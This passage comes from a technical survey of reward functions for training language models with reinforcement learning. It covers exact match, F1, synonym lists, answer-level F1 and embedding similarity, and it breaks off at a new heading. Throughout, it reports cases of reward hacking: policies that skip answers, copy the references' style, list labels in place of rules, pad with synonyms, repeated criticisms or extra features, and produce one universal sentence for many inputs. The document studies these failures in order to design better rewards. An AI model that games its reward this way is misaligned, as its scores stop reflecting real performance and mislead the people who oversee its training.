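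| Reward used in training | 7B model: exact match | 7B model: token F1 | 3B model: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 |
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 |

Training on plain F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when the results were measured by F1. Over the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, the F1-trained model's answers were about 18% longer. The incentive to add a second guess may have contributed to the extra length, but adding details would also lengthen answers.

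Training with F1 then collapsed, as the policy increasingly finished without giving any answer. The answers it did give stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn 0, so skipping an answer that is likely to be wrong loses no reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives 0 in both cases. F1 should even encourage answering, since it often gives a wrong answer some credit for shared words.

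Their remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the policy never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

The collapse stopped, and the 7B model's average rose to 0.429, slightly above the 0.422 from exact match. The model scored higher than the exact-match model on five of the seven question sets and lower on the other two.

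This is weak evidence that F1 is the better reward, because the exact-match run had no such penalties and might have gained from them too. Other choices mattered more. Dropping the instruction to reason before each step raised the exact-match average from 0.403 to 0.422. Replacing PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler training method, raised it to 0.437. Xu and colleagues' final system, which combines REINFORCE with F1 and the penalties, reached 0.442, only 0.005 more.

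Plain exact match has also performed well against more elaborate rewards. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three methods that also assign credit to individual search steps. Exact match on the final answer gave the best average in three of five settings. But the paper also measured success by exact match, which favours models that have learned the style of the reference answers. How F1 compares with a judge as a reward is a separate question, and answering it requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on wording.

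### Can a policy hack exact match?

Gupta and Joshi report that the developers of PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, call exact match unhackable. This is nearly true in one sense. If the reference answers are right and the comparison is strict, no wrong answer earns a reward, and neither padding nor persuasive language helps.

Loosening the comparison can remove this protection. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A policy that learned to round carelessly would lose little reward under this rule.

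Even under strict exact match, a policy can raise its score by copying the references' style. Kamalloo and colleagues' results suggest how large this effect can be. When they put 64 sample questions and answers in InstructGPT's prompt, its exact-match score rose from 12.6% to 33.9%, but its accuracy under human judgment rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%, so most of the exact-match gain came from wording. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to put their answers in the box that a mathematics checker required. Such copying makes a rising training score hard to interpret, and it can teach a policy to omit useful details.

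A model may also answer correctly without learning the intended skill. Zhao and colleagues wanted to teach models to search, but for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, the document collection lacked some of the necessary evidence. The policy still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, probably from memory or by guessing. For 831 of them, every rollout was correct, so those questions had no effect on training. The other 866 had both correct and incorrect rollouts, so training reinforced whatever searches happened to precede a correct answer. Models trained with the incomplete collection scored 2 to 6 points lower than models trained with a repaired one.

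Policies can also learn to exploit this gap. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which models had to find a general rule behind a set of examples. The checker verified only that the proposed rule gave each example the correct label. Some models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard problems. A stricter comparison wouldn't have prevented this, because every label on the list was correct.

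## Do lists of accepted synonyms solve the problem?

A synonym list keeps the exact-match rule but adds more reference answers. If the list for the warbler photograph includes the Latin name, "Vermivora chrysoptera", that answer earns full reward. The whole answer still has to match one entry, so "golden-winged or blue-winged warbler" earns nothing. A simple list therefore resists padding as well as exact match does, as long as its entries are right. But a person or a program has to write those entries for tens of thousands of training questions.

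### Where the entries come from

Some datasets come with several reference answers per question. Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, has an average of 1.74 because different annotators marked different words in the same passage. One might mark "Lenin" and another "Chairman Lenin", but nobody tried to list all his names.

Databases of people, places and things supply many more synonyms. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) looked up each reference answer in Freebase, one such database, and added every alias they found. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park" and "Land Shark Stadium". For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used aliases that its creators had collected from Wikipedia. They then scored the same systems with and without the aliases, and checked by hand 50 answers per dataset that counted as correct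 only with the aliases.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| References with known aliases | 72% | 88% | 32% |
| Accepted answers per question, before and after | 1.7 → 13.0 | 1.0 → 14.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 |
| Exact-match score, original references | 34.9 | 49.9 | 18.9 |
| Exact-match score, with aliases | 36.4 | 54.7 | 19.6 |
| Newly accepted answers that were correct | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

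The new entries were nearly always right, but they recovered few answers outside TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are named entities. Databases store names, so they are little help with an answer like "because the river froze".

Wikipedia's links are another source of synonyms, because the words an editor links to an article are often another name for its subject. *'Tis but Thy Name* (Huang, 2022) collected about 5.8 million pairs of names this way.

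A taxonomy can supply the scientific name and its older versions for species, chemicals and other things that specialists classify. Language models can also write variants. The emotion-recognition system described below asks a model ten times for the different forms of each word and merges the results, because each request may return a different list.

### Missing, ambiguous and overly broad entries

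Even a long list leaves out correct answers. No database is likely to contain "the early Polish state" as an alias of "Poland". In Kamalloo and colleagues' test, even a complete set of synonyms would have recovered only about half of the correct answers that exact match rejected. Adding aliases doesn't fix an outdated reference answer either. *CFMatch* (2024), which adds names from Wikidata, gives the example of a 2016 dataset that lists "Burj Khalifa" as the tallest building in the world. Once someone completes a taller one, every alias of "Burj Khalifa" will be wrong too.

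Other entries are right in one context and wrong in another. For example, an editor may link the word "album" to a particular album, but "album" is not its name. For this reason, Huang removed links from ordinary dictionary words to named things. In a small check of 50 pairs per version, two annotators found that 98% of the labels were right with this filter and 91% without it.

Si and colleagues found more such errors when they used aliases in training, though not in reinforcement learning. Their program searched Wikipedia passages for any accepted answer and treated each passage that contained one as a training example. Of 50 examples per dataset that the aliases had added, 48 were correct for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and 31 for SQuAD, a reading test whose questions people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Training with aliases raised the score on Natural Questions from 34.9 to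 35.8 under the original references, but lowered it on SQuAD from 18.9 to 18.3.

Three of the SQuAD errors illustrate the problem:

| Question | Reference | Alias | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many phyla did a 2007 study reclassify? | 3 | III | The program found "III" in the name of a plant classification system |
| What is Everton football club's semi-official nickname? | the people's club | Everton F. C. | The question asks for one particular name |
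| What city in France did the torch relay start at? | Paris | France | The database entry was wrong |

The same kind of list was about 95% accurate or better in the first check and 62% accurate on SQuAD in the second. The strings in the first check came from systems trying to answer the question, while those in the second came from a search for anything that matched. Reinforcement learning starts out like the first case but can become more like the second, because the policy writes more of whatever earns a reward. In the last two rows of the table, the bad alias appears almost word for word in the question. If many entries had this flaw, a policy could earn rewards by repeating the question's subject.

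An entry can also be too broad, as "France" is. Suppose a list built from a taxonomy accepts "warbler" for every species of warbler. A policy that can't tell the species apart then does best by always answering "warbler", and earns no extra reward for learning the difference.

### Several wordings or several answers?

A list can also confuse different wordings of one answer with different answers to the same question. "NDZ" and "Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma" are two wordings of one answer. But one training question, which asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love?", has more than one answer, because the performer, Rodney Crowell, has recorded for labels belonging to both Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment. The dataset's reference is Warner, so exact match gives no reward to a policy that answers Sony.

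Naming both companies is better than naming one, whereas repeating an answer in other words adds nothing. A simple list treats the two cases alike, giving a reward of 1 for either company and 0 for an answer that names both.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, built a training set that keeps the two apart. They started with 49,938 questions that mostly had one reference each and looked for further answers in four steps:

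1. *Sample.* Five models that can use a search engine each answered every question 16 times, producing about 4 million attempts.
2. *Filter.* A language model removed answers that meant the same as the reference. If one of the five models never found the reference to a question, Zhang and colleagues discarded all its attempts at that question, on the grounds that it probably couldn't solve it. After they removed duplicates, 208,829 attempts remained.
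3. *Verify.* Four other language models checked whether the search results supported each answer. An answer needed three votes out of four, which left 19,529 attempts.
4. *Group.* Another model put answers with the same meaning together, and kept one as the main answer and the rest as its aliases.

Requiring more votes made the accepted answers more reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 accepted answers at each threshold and agreed with 64% when one vote was enough, 96% with three votes and 99% with four. Requiring four would have halved the number of accepted attempts. Of all the questions, 19% had at least one alternative answer. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the share was 27.6%.

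The reward is based on an F1 score that counts whole answers, unlike token F1, which counts words. Precision is the number of references matched divided by the number of answers given, and recall is the number matched divided by the number of references. If the policy follows the required format and matches at least one reference, it earns

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,(1 - \text{AnsF1}), \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

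A well-formatted answer that matches nothing earns 0.1, and a badly formatted one earns 0. For the record-label question, with "WMG" stored as an alias of Warner Music Group, the rewards would be:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | AnsF1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner Music Group | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Warner Music Group, Sony Music Entertainment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both of these and Universal | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
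| Warner Music Group, WMG | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Universal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

In the fourth row, the policy gives the same company twice. This counts as two answers but only one match, so the repetition lowers the reward.

Wrong guesses reduce the reward less. In the earlier example, the policy gives Poland a 40% chance of being the only reference, Austria 30% and Prussia 20%. Naming one country earns 0.46 on average, two 0.64 and all three 0.73. Adding guesses stops helping once the policy is fairly sure of its first. If its first guess has an 80% chance and its second 5%, adding the second lowers the expected reward from 0.82 to 0.75.

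The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty for an extra guess. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.2, any response with at least one match received a reward of 0.8 or more, and the policy quickly learned to list many answers. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the policy gave almost exactly one answer per question, even when several were correct. They chose 0.4 because the number of answers settled at a moderate level with that value.

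A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged an AnsF1 of 48.4% on four sets of multi-step questions, compared with 44.4% for a model trained on the same questions with only the original references. Some of this gain may come from guessing. On MuSiQue, the model gave more than one answer to 47% of questions, although Zhang and colleagues' procedure found alternative answers for only about 20% of the test questions. The procedure probably misses some alternatives, but the model also scored lowest on MuSiQue, and extra guesses help most when a model is unsure. AmbigQA is a fairer test because people wrote its alternative answers. The model scored 48.1% there, compared with 44.6% for the one trained on single references.

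*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) doesn't need a penalty for extra answers because it fixes the number of answers, so the policy can't gain by adding more. The prompt asks for $K$ different answers, and the reward depends on how many are correct. If only one answer is correct, though, the policy gets the same reward wherever that answer appears among the $K$ guesses, so it has no reason to indicate which guess is most likely.

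### Emotion words and free synonyms

The clearest case of a policy exploiting a synonym list comes from emotion recognition. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch a video clip of a person and name that person's emotions in its own words. People had labelled each clip with one or more emotion words. The model might write "joyful" where the annotator wrote "happy", so the reward groups words before comparing them:

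1. *Word forms.* "Happier" and "happiness" become "happy".
2. *Synonyms.* "Joyful" also becomes "happy", using synonyms that a language model wrote.
3. *Emotion wheels.* An emotion wheel is a circular chart with broad emotions near the center and finer ones further out. The program replaces each outer word with the broad emotion it belongs to. Psychologists don't agree on one wheel, so it does this separately for five of them.
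4. *Comparison.* The program removes duplicates and compares the two sets of groups.

If $G_k$ is the grouping under wheel $k$, $Y$ the annotators' words and $\hat{Y}$ the model's, then

$$\text{precision}_k = \frac{|G_k(Y) \cap G_k(\hat{Y})|}{|G_k(\hat{Y})|}, \qquad \text{recall}_k = \frac{|G_k(Y) \cap G_k(\hat{Y})|}{|G_k(Y)|}$$

The reward is the F1 of these two, averaged over the five wheels.

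Lian and colleagues first gave their model ordinary training on about 31,000 clips, then applied GRPO with 1,000 carefully labelled ones. The model scored 68.39 on 532 test clips, compared with 62.52 for the group's earlier model, AffectGPT. Training AffectGPT on the additional clips without reinforcement learning raised its score only to 62.84. But the new model also began to answer with long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant.

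The loophole exists because the denominator of the precision formula counts groups of words, not individual words. Suppose the annotators wrote "happy" and "surprised". The answer "happy" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. "Happy, joyful, happiness" gets the same F1 because all three words fall into one group. If each word counted separately, as in A²Search, precision would fall to 0.33 and F1 to 0.40.

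The extra words did no harm because adding synonyms carries no penalty. Lian and colleagues point out that synonyms can also help, because each one is another chance to match a label. The five wheels probably add to this effect, since two words in the same group on one wheel can be in different groups on another. A list of near-synonyms therefore covers more of the possible groupings.

### Three penalties for long lists

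As a remedy, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model wrote more emotion words ($n$) than the annotators had ($m$). The table shows the three versions they tried, with the penalty each gives an answer with six emotion words when the annotators wrote three. The scores come from the wheel-based measure, without the penalty.

| Penalty when $n > m$ | Value for $n = 6$, $m = 3$ | Score, single run | Mean of three runs | Overlong answers? |
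|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | not reported | yes |
| $1/(n - m + 1)$ | 0.25 | 67.60 | 67.74 | no |
| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 | no |
| $\log m / \log n$ | 0.61 | 68.05 | 68.00 | no |

All three stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than one point. Even that drop may not reflect worse answers, because the test used the same measure that the unpenalized model had learned to exploit. If the measure had penalized redundant words, the unpenalized model might well have scored lowest.

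Lian and colleagues advise against the first penalty, which led to what they call reward degradation. Their results don't clearly favor either of the other two. The logarithmic version scored higher in the single run but slightly lower on average over three runs, and the differences are within the variation between runs. It is the mildest of the three penalties in the example, but if the annotators wrote only one word, $\log m$ is zero, and any second word reduces the reward to zero.

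The penalties didn't remove every side effect. With the logarithmic penalty, the model improved greatly at recognizing basic emotions, but its scores fell slightly on all four tests that only involve classifying a clip as positive or negative. Lian and colleagues think this happened partly because the model kept adding fine-grained emotions where one simple label was enough.

### Padding under other coverage rewards

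The same behavior appears in tasks that don't involve synonyms, whenever the reward depends on how much of a reference the answer covers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two responses and explain which is better. They rewarded each explanation for agreeing with criticisms that people had written about the same responses. At first they measured agreement by recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model also made. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its results on standard tests got worse even as its reward rose.

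Recall had looked like the best choice before training. On 49 hand-labelled explanations, with Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing all the criticisms, recall identified the good ones with 94% accuracy, compared with 86% for F1 and 80% for precision. However, none of those explanations came from a model rewarded for recall.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical criticisms. This could raise precision if the program counted every copy as a match. With one valid criticism and one invalid one, precision is 0.50, but it would rise to 0.75 if the valid one appeared three times. The researchers then instructed the language model that compares the criticisms to check for repetition first. A²Search penalizes repeated answers automatically, because it counts several answers that match the same reference as one match.

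The damage from padding is usually hard to measure because nobody knows each answer's true score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate that score. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy has to explain the decision by naming the features that determined it, and the program can identify exactly which ones did.

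A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on recall alone, so naming irrelevant features did not lower its reward. On test cases, its recall-based score reached 0.974, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. The average number of features it named rose from 6.1 to 7.4 over training. Two models trained on the exact reward ended at 0.838 and 0.905 and named fewer than four features each. The recall result comes from a single run, but in a second implementation the recall-trained model also finished below the one trained on the exact reward, by 0.122.

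As the policy padded its explanations with more features, their average length fell from 70 words to 60, so a word limit would not have prevented the padding. The penalty has to be based on the number of items the policy adds, whether those are features, criticisms or emotions.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any reward based on recall. This helps only if irrelevant items are common enough to lower precision. They tested a model that had learned to pad its answers under a related reward, which checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. On real access rules, the model named nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965. Its precision was still 0.702 because most of the features it named counted as relevant. Its F1 of 0.779 was the highest among the models compared, although the differences were within the margin of error.

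## Can embedding similarity measure sameness of meaning?

Embedding similarity can score any answer by how close its embedding is to the reference's, whereas a synonym list accepts only the wordings someone put on it. But closeness depends on topic and wording as well as meaning, so a wrong answer on the right topic can score very high.

### How the score works

An embedding model's vectors usually contain several hundred numbers or more. Training brings the vectors of matching texts, such as a sentence and its translation, closer together and pushes other pairs apart. The checker then compares the answer $y$ with the reference $y^*$ by cosine similarity:

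$$s(y, y^*) = \frac{f(y) \cdot f(y^*)}{\|f(y)\|\,\|f(y^*)\|}$$

Here $f$ is the embedding model. The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 doesn't mean that two texts share 70% of their meaning. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) used a model called CLIP to compare 560 concept phrases with the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The phrases' average similarity to their nearest category was 0.71, and the highest was 0.94.

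Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to explain exam answers. Explanations in their dataset all had similar vectors, so they subtracted a baseline:

$$R = 4\left[\cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{reference}}) - \cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{average}})\right]$$

The last vector is the average embedding of a random set of explanations. Text that merely sounds like an explanation raises both cosines, so it gains little. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same correction, with a factor of 2, for statements that summarize a group's shared views.

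*BERTScore* compares texts word by word. It gives each token its own vector, which depends on the words around it, and pairs the token with its closest match in the other text:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{a \in y} \max_{b \in y^*} \cos(a, b), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{b \in y^*} \max_{a \in y} \cos(a, b)$$

The score is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$. It works like token F1, except that similar words earn partial credit. Developers have used it to reward longer answers, such as summaries. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reward dialogue for film characters.

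### Why wrong answers score high

Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that this makes them insensitive to negation and to opposites, which occur in much the same contexts. The names of closely related species, such as golden-winged and blue-winged warblers, probably have similar vectors too, because people write about them in similar sentences.

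Embedding similarity can be misleading, as results from Angheben and colleagues on naming cars and aircraft show. A language model grader accepted 76.7% of the answers from LLaVA-OV 7B, but only 18.1% of those from a system that used CLIP to retrieve a name for each photograph. Yet the retrieval system's answers had higher embedding similarity to the references, 39.7 against 31.9 on a scale of 100. LLaVA-OV's answers almost never contained the reference name, so they were probably true but vague, like "airplane". Embedding similarity can apparently be higher for a wrong but specific name than for a correct general one.

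Changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and barely move its vector:

| Pair of texts | Cosine | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence on grant funding, with and without "very well" | 0.96 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) |
| The same pair after negating one sentence | 0.98 | *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* |
| "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", in a longer instruction | 0.96 | Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* |

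Frias attributes such results to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the original words. In his test sentences, word overlap with the original instruction was about 0.72 for reversals but only 0.06 for full restatements.

The vectors contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in CLIP-type models, adding "not" moves a text's vector in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of its length. If the original and negated vectors have equal length, their cosine similarity is still about 0.95. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) similarly found that a simple classifier could distinguish opposites from synonyms using a language model's internal activity, although cosine similarity could not.

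Some embedding models also do better than others. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of word overlap, the two best of nine configurations scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But rollouts aren't matched for word overlap, so a correct answer in new words can compete with a wrong answer that copies most of the reference.

Even large, recent embedding models have difficulty with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, using questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The best result for any number format was 74%, and results for four-digit numbers were at chance. This task is harder than recognizing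 that an answer and a reference contain the same number, so the results don't measure the error rate of a cosine reward. But they suggest that a wrong year or percentage may reduce a policy's reward very little.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

Suppose four rollouts have cosines of 0.82, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.85. These numbers are illustrative. The differences are tiny and may reflect only word order or an extra adjective. The mean is 0.835 and the standard deviation 0.0112, which gives these advantages:

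| Cosine | Advantage under GRPO | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | −1.34 | −0.015 |
| 0.84 | +0.45 | +0.005 |
| 0.83 | −0.45 | −0.005 |
| 0.85 | +1.34 | +0.015 |

Scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages, although they are 20 times as far apart. GRPO uses only the relative spacing of the scores, so a meaningless gap can produce the same advantages as a large one.

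If all four answers are correct, an update based on cosine similarity teaches the policy to imitate the reference's wording. If all four are wrong, the policy still gets a full-strength update toward whichever answer is closest to the reference, whereas exact match would give each one 0 and leave the policy unchanged.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this effect in image generation and calls it an "illusory advantage". The reward model gives similar pictures nearly identical scores. Dividing by their small standard deviation exaggerates the differences between the scores, and the policy learns to exploit those differences.

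Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because GRPO's formula cancels the effect of adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by one. The factor of 4 in Pappone and colleagues' formula matters only because they also add other rewards, and the factor changes how much similarity counts relative to them. In the film-dialogue system, Wang and colleagues standardize each of four rewards separately before combining them. A reward that barely varies within a group can then have as much influence as one that varies widely.

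Developers can leave out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes. Groups with nearly equal scores then have little effect, as the last column of the table shows. But the variant also shrinks a useful signal if 0.85 belongs to the only correct answer and 0.82 to a wrong one. It doesn't correct the order of the scores, so a wrong answer with the highest cosine still gets the largest advantage.

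Fine-grained scores can be useful. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) argues that GRPO suits open-ended tasks, where answers vary in quality rather than being strictly right or wrong. This requires higher scores to mean better answers, even when the scores are close.

### Thresholds

A threshold can remove some of the meaningless differences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. Their similarity reward is

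$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

They set the threshold $\tau$ at the minimal quality the model had reached before reinforcement learning. If $\tau$ were 0.6, a cosine of 0.8 would earn 0.5, and anything up to 0.6 would earn nothing. This stops the policy from learning from differences among poor translations. It doesn't help with the four scores in the earlier example, because they are all above 0.6. The formula widens the gaps between them by the same factor, which GRPO then cancels.

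A reward with fixed steps would remove those differences. In emotion recognition, *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a cosine of at least 0.7, 0.5 for one between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0 for anything lower. All four answers would then get 1 and have no effect on training. But a step exaggerates small differences between scores on either side of it. With a single cutoff at 0.835, the answers at 0.83 and 0.84 would get rewards of 0 and 1, and advantages of −1 and +1.

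It is also hard to find a cutoff that separates right answers from wrong ones. Frias tested cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95 that software developers already use or recommend. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected. It never exceeded 0.700, and the median was 0.525. These correspond to Youden's $J$ values of 0.40 and 0.05.

One of the programs he examined grades answers with a similarity cutoff of 0.8. On his sentence pairs, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong ones, depending on the embedding model, and its $J$ ranged from 0.025 to 0.175. Even if its errors were random, the training signal would be very weak.

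Another system was supposed to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. It accepted every rewrite because its cutoff was a cosine of 0.60, and even the 56 altered instructions had cosines of 0.832 to 0.9997 with the originals. The 15 faithful rewrites ranged from 0.869 to 0.993, so no cutoff could have separated the two groups. The system did worst at ranking changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantities.

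These tests are small and deliberately difficult. The main set had 80 pairs, all labelled by one person. Ordinary rollouts also include answers on entirely different subjects, which a cutoff should reject more easily. But training makes those answers less common, leaving more of the close ones that are hard for embedding models.

Some developers add other checks. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) combines cosine similarity with named-entity overlap and a model that tests whether the answer and the reference imply or contradict each other. An answer earns +1 if the combined score passes a threshold and −1 otherwise. A contradiction check seems well suited to catching negation, but it may not work reliably on new material. When Frias tried such a model in place of cosine similarity, it ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones 83% of the time on his first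 collection and 53% on a second.

### Where the reward has worked

Cosine rewards have done best with longer answers that can take many forms. Pappone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exams, each of which came with a tutor's explanation. The cosine reward applied only to the model's explanation, which was compared with the tutor's. The multiple-choice answer earned a separate reward for an exact match, and two other rewards encouraged the required format and visible reasoning.

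They then replaced the similarity reward with alternatives and asked three language models to compare the resulting explanations. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the larger the gap between two ratings, the more likely the higher-rated side is to win.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity plus ROUGE | 1542 |
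| ROUGE, a measure of word overlap | 1507 |
| Language-model judge | 1481 |
| Baseline model | 1467 |

The 47-point lead over ROUGE means winning about 57% of comparisons, and the 88-point lead over the baseline means winning about 62%. The judge-trained model also varied more between evaluation runs. These results are good evidence that a small embedding model can be a useful reward for explanations, and that a judge isn't necessarily better.

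However, the choice between these rewards made almost no difference to accuracy on a related reasoning test. Training raised the baseline model's score from 46.5% to 58.1% with embedding similarity and to 58.0% with either ROUGE or the judge. The Elo scores may also partly reflect a preference for a certain style, since language models did the rating.

Zhang and colleagues had more mixed results. They gave Qwen3-4B a brief round of ordinary training on 5,000 examples, then trained it on the rest using GRPO with the similarity reward. For translation, this raised average similarity to the references from 0.559 to 0.716. Similarity was the training reward, but BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, also rose, from 0.395 to 0.452.

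Ordinary training on all the translation examples worked even better, reaching a similarity of 0.828 and a BLEU score of 0.601. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, its translations won 59.2% of the time and those from reinforcement learning won 33.5%. For headlines, the reinforcement-learning model won 51.2% to 35.1%, although its headlines had less in common with the references. A good headline may not resemble the reference much, so copying the reference is less useful for headlines than for translations.

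The translation model trained with the similarity reward also kept more of its earlier ability, scoring 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 after full ordinary training. The reward may not be the reason, because the reinforcement learning used a learning rate 40 times lower and made one pass through the data instead of three.

Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared cosine similarity with exact match more directly in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*. They rewarded two models for correctly continuing a text, using the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the predicted and actual tokens at each position. On 12 tasks with long inputs, one model averaged 16.9 with cosine similarity and 16.6 with exact match, and the other averaged 17.0 and 16.5. These gains are small, and the method compares individual tokens rather than whole answers.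 Results were best with continuations of five tokens and fell at seven, and Hwang and colleagues report that the reward deteriorates as continuations get longer.

### What policies learn to exploit

Cosine similarity can encourage a policy to hedge. Suppose that it gives each possible reference $i$ a probability $p_i$. If all vectors have length 1, an answer with vector $v$ has an expected reward of

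$$\sum_i p_i\,(v \cdot u_i) = v \cdot \sum_i p_i u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of reference $i$. The best answer is therefore the one closest in direction to the weighted average of the references, even if no reference says anything like it.

For example, a policy might give golden-winged and blue-winged warbler equal probability. If the two names have a cosine of 0.9, naming either one earns 0.95 on average. An answer whose vector lies halfway between them earns 0.975, and "golden-winged or blue-winged warbler" may well come close to that. The gain is small, but GRPO can magnify it, so embedding similarity may reward padding just as containment does.

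In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained machine translation models to raise their scores on several automatic measures. One was BLEURT, a neural network that reads a translation and a reference and predicts a quality score. They used minimum risk training, which, like reinforcement learning, makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

For English to German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to translate many different inputs as the same clumsy praise for a hotel's location and staff. One version appeared 689 times in a test of 3,003 sentences, and a nearly identical one 386 times. The sentence scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". Yan and colleagues traced the behavior partly to the many hotel reviews in the translation data, which probably also influenced BLEURT.

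BLEURT learns its score from examples instead of calculating a cosine, so this failure doesn't directly apply to it. Training on BERTScore caused no such collapse, and most other measures improved slightly. This may be because BERTScore matches every word in the reference, which makes it harder to write one sentence that scores well against all references. But BERTScore rose by only 0.7%, so training had not changed the model much.

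Image captioning produced a milder failure. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) rewarded captions for being close to the photograph in CLIP's vector space, without using reference captions. The captions became more distinctive. A search system given only the caption found the right photograph on its first try 42.5% of the time, up from 20.9% for a model trained on word overlap. But the captions also picked up stray words, as in "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn", because CLIP had been trained to match pictures with text, not to recognize good grammar.

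Cho and colleagues then trained CLIP's text model to recognize captions with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added a grammar score to the reward. This removed most of the repetition. The search system's success rate fell to 35.8%, but people preferred the new captions 51.0% of the time and the word-overlap model's captions 30.8% of the time.

Experiments from 2026 show similar but milder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that their policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese, because their embedding model handled both languages and could score a mixture highly. They added a rule that checks the answer's script. *DP-RFT* (2026) trained models to write artificial text resembling private documents. Rewarding similarity alone made the text more similar to the documents but noticeably less useful for its intended task, so the final system also rewards following the prompt.

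Embedding-based scores are sometimes a poor guide. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compared two instructions as part of a reward and found that word-level F1 worked better than BERTScore or embedding similarity. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity, using pairs of better and worse attempts. When the pairs were chosen by BERTScore, the reconstructions' own BERTScore hardly changed, and they preserved slightly less of the original's gist and detail. When a language-model judge chose the pairs, both improved substantially, even though BERTScore fell.

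## How accurately can a language model judge whether two answers agree?

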